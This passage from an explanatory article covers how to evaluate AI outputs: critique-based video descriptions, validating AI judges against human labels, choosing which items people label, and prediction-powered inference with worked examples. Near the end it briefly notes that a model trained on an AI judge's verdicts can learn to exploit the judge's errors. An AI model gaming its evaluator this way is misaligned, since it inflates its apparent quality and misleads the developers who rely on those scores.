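3. A trained annotator watches the video and writes a critique, saying what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
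4. The model rewrites the description, and the annotator revises the critique until nothing is wrong.
5. A reviewer checks the result.

One draft describing four men with water balloons included a blue balloon that wasn't in the video and put one man on the wrong side of another. The annotator's critique corrected both errors, and the model rewrote the text. Labelling the features first matters because someone correcting a fluent draft may not notice what it leaves out.

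Describing each video with the help of AI drafts took about 15 minutes, the same as in a pilot where crowd workers wrote descriptions from scratch, but the finished descriptions averaged 405 words instead of 110. Cen and colleagues' annotators rated the crowd workers' descriptions 3.2 out of 5, the AI drafts 3.9 and the finished versions 5.0. The perfect score means little, because annotators from the same project had corrected those descriptions until they could find nothing wrong. Cen and colleagues also say that 95% of the descriptions were accurate after one round of criticism, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.4 rounds for the descriptions of where things are.

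The effect on training is better evidence that the human work was worth paying for. Cen and colleagues trained a small model on the critiques and tested whether it could tell a corrected description from the draft. It succeeded 89.8% of the time when trained on reviewed critiques, 73.1% when trained on critiques that no reviewer had checked, and 62.0% when trained on critiques written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test descriptions came from the same process, so these figures measure how well the model learned the project's standard.

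The workflow suits this task because the annotator can see the video. Someone correcting an AI's summary of a medical trial would need the knowledge to notice its mistakes, however the work is divided between the person and the AI.

### Validating an AI judge

Before replacing people with an AI judge, a developer should compare its verdicts with human labels on items it hasn't seen. A common test is whether it agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. Gehrmann asked several general AI models whether summaries contained only what the original article supported, using 7,793 summaries that people had labelled. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, and the people had agreed with one another 73% of the time. On that test, most of the models look about as good as a person. But a smaller model trained on human labels for this task correlated more strongly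 with the human labels (0.59) than the general models did (0.42 to 0.50).

A developer who picks the AI judge that agrees most often with humans may pick the less accurate one. Suppose a majority of non-experts picks the wrong answer on 17 of 100 pairs, all where the wrong answer sounds more convincing. An AI judge that is right on all 100 pairs will agree with the majority on 83. Another that repeats the 17 mistakes and adds five of its own will agree on 95 but be right on only 78.

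Agreement with non-experts therefore shows that an AI judge can stand in for those non-experts. That is enough when their preference is the ground truth, as when a company wants to know which of two replies its customers would like. For questions of fact, the developer needs reference judgements, at least on the items where the AI and the non-experts disagree and on some where they agree. Swapping the order of the two answers and padding one of them is also worthwhile, because Gehrmann's survey found that order, length and a confident tone can sway AI judges and reward models.

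### Choosing which items people label

People can label only some of the items, and with a few dozen labels, the measured agreement between the AI judge and people depends heavily on which items are chosen. Metric Match, a selection method by Unell and colleagues, reduces this effect by picking a set on which the judge agrees with other models about as much as it does overall. For example, if the judge's average correlation with the other models is 0.70 across 1,000 summaries, and three random sets of 50 give 0.61, 0.79 and 0.70, people score only the third set. The judge's correlation with people on that set is then the estimate for all 1,000.

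Compared with random selection, this selection method cut the error of the estimate by 18.7% on average and gave the closer estimate in about 84% of comparisons. It did better in a smaller share, 65%, when the goal was only to decide whether a judge was good enough to use. The method can fail if the models all miss something that people notice, because a set that looks typical based on the models' outputs may contain unusually few of the items on which people would disagree.

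A developer with only a few human labels can adjust an AI judge to fit them. American Express' *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026) describes AutoMetrics, a tool built with Stanford researchers. It combines existing metrics with criteria written by an AI, and uses fewer than 100 human ratings to set the weight of each. At best, its correlation with human ratings was 33.4% higher than an ordinary AI judge's, and the gains levelled off at about 80 ratings.

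### Do AI judges already beat non-experts?

Gehrmann writes that "in many cases" metrics and reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve them. Gehrmann gives no figures for this and cites three papers on building reward models and their training data.

In Freitag and colleagues' translation study, most automatic metrics came closer to the professionals' ranking than the competition's own human scores did. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model beat the majority vote of online workers by seven points. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and AI judges read debates about disputed COVID-19 claims. AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

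The claim is probably true for translation and for facts that anyone can look up, and models have improved since most of these tests. But the human judges in these comparisons often had little practice. Jain and colleagues' individual workers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained experience, which closed more than half of the gap. AI judges also did poorly on some tasks. GPT-5 could tell Cen and colleagues' corrected video descriptions from the drafts only 59.5% of the time.

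### Correcting the AI judge's average

A developer who wants to know how often a system's outputs are acceptable doesn't need a perfect AI judge, because it is possible to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference. The AI judge scores everything, people score a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the overall figure:

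corrected rate = AI rate on everything + (human rate on the sample − AI rate on the sample)

Suppose the AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People also judge 400 of them and pass 72%, while the AI passes 80% of the same 400. The corrected estimate is 80% + (72% − 80%) = 72%.

In this case the human labels alone would have given the same answer. The AI's scores change the estimate when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the AI had passed 83% of the 400 and people had passed 75%, the sample would have contained too many good outputs, and the correction would still give 80% + (75% − 83%) = 72%.

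The uncertainty has two sources, the AI's average and the correction:

standard error = √(variance of the AI's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of (human − AI) / 400)

To work this out, the developer counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The variance of the AI's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The second variance is that of the human verdict minus the AI's, which depends on how often they disagree about individual outputs. Suppose people fail 40 of the outputs the AI passed and pass 8 that it failed. The difference is then −1 for 40 outputs, +1 for 8 and 0 for the other 352, so its variance is 48/400 − 0.08², or 0.114. The combined estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 75%. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and matching the combined method would take about 670 of them.

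A bad AI judge makes the estimate less precise. If people failed 80 of the outputs it passed and passed 48 that it failed, the estimate would still be 72%, but its standard error would rise to 2.8 points. The developer should then give the AI's scores less weight or ignore them. The sample also has to be random. If the 400 outputs were ones users had complained about, the AI's error on them would be a poor guide to its error on the rest. A set chosen by Metric Match doesn't suit this method either, because Unell and colleagues deliberately gave up random selection to get a smaller typical error.

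The correction moves the AI's average to what human judges would have given, so any error the judges share remains. Suppose they pass some outputs only because the outputs sound confident, and careful experts would pass 65%. The corrected estimate would still be 72%, and more labels from the same judges would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Having experts judge the 400 sampled outputs would bring the estimate to about 65%, so a random sample like this is a good use of a small expert budget. The method also corrects only the average. The AI's verdicts on individual outputs don't change, and a model trained on them can still learn to exploit their errors.

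### Copying people or following a rule

Some people object that an AI judge can only copy human judgement, since it learned from human-written text and often from human labels. If so, replacing people saves money but can't improve the labels. The usual reply is that a model can apply a stated rule more consistently than people, who get tired and change their standards over an afternoon.

The objection is right that the standard comes from people. Even Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, which beat the online workers, was graded against labels from more careful people. But it got its answers by searching for evidence on every claim, not by copying the workers, who could also have searched but often didn't do it well. An AI judge can therefore be better than the people it replaces when the rule is clear and following it mostly takes patience.

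Some evidence suggests that AI judges are also consistent. In Gehrmann's test with summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time. But the models matched the human labels no more often than people matched each other, so they may share a standard slightly different from the one in the instructions. Gehrmann also cites two studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to how well AI judges performed, and suggests that the models rely on a built-in standard of quality. Those studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions better.

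A developer can test whether an AI judge is applying a rule by changing the rule. Given the two oven answers, the judge should choose 176.67°C when asked which is more accurate and 180°C when asked which is more helpful. If it chooses the same answer both times, it isn't applying the rule.

Consistency is a disadvantage when the judge is wrong. Ten people who misread a rule will often misread it in different ways, so a vote can remove some of their mistakes. One model that misreads it will make the same mistake on every item, and asking it ten times won't help. Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.
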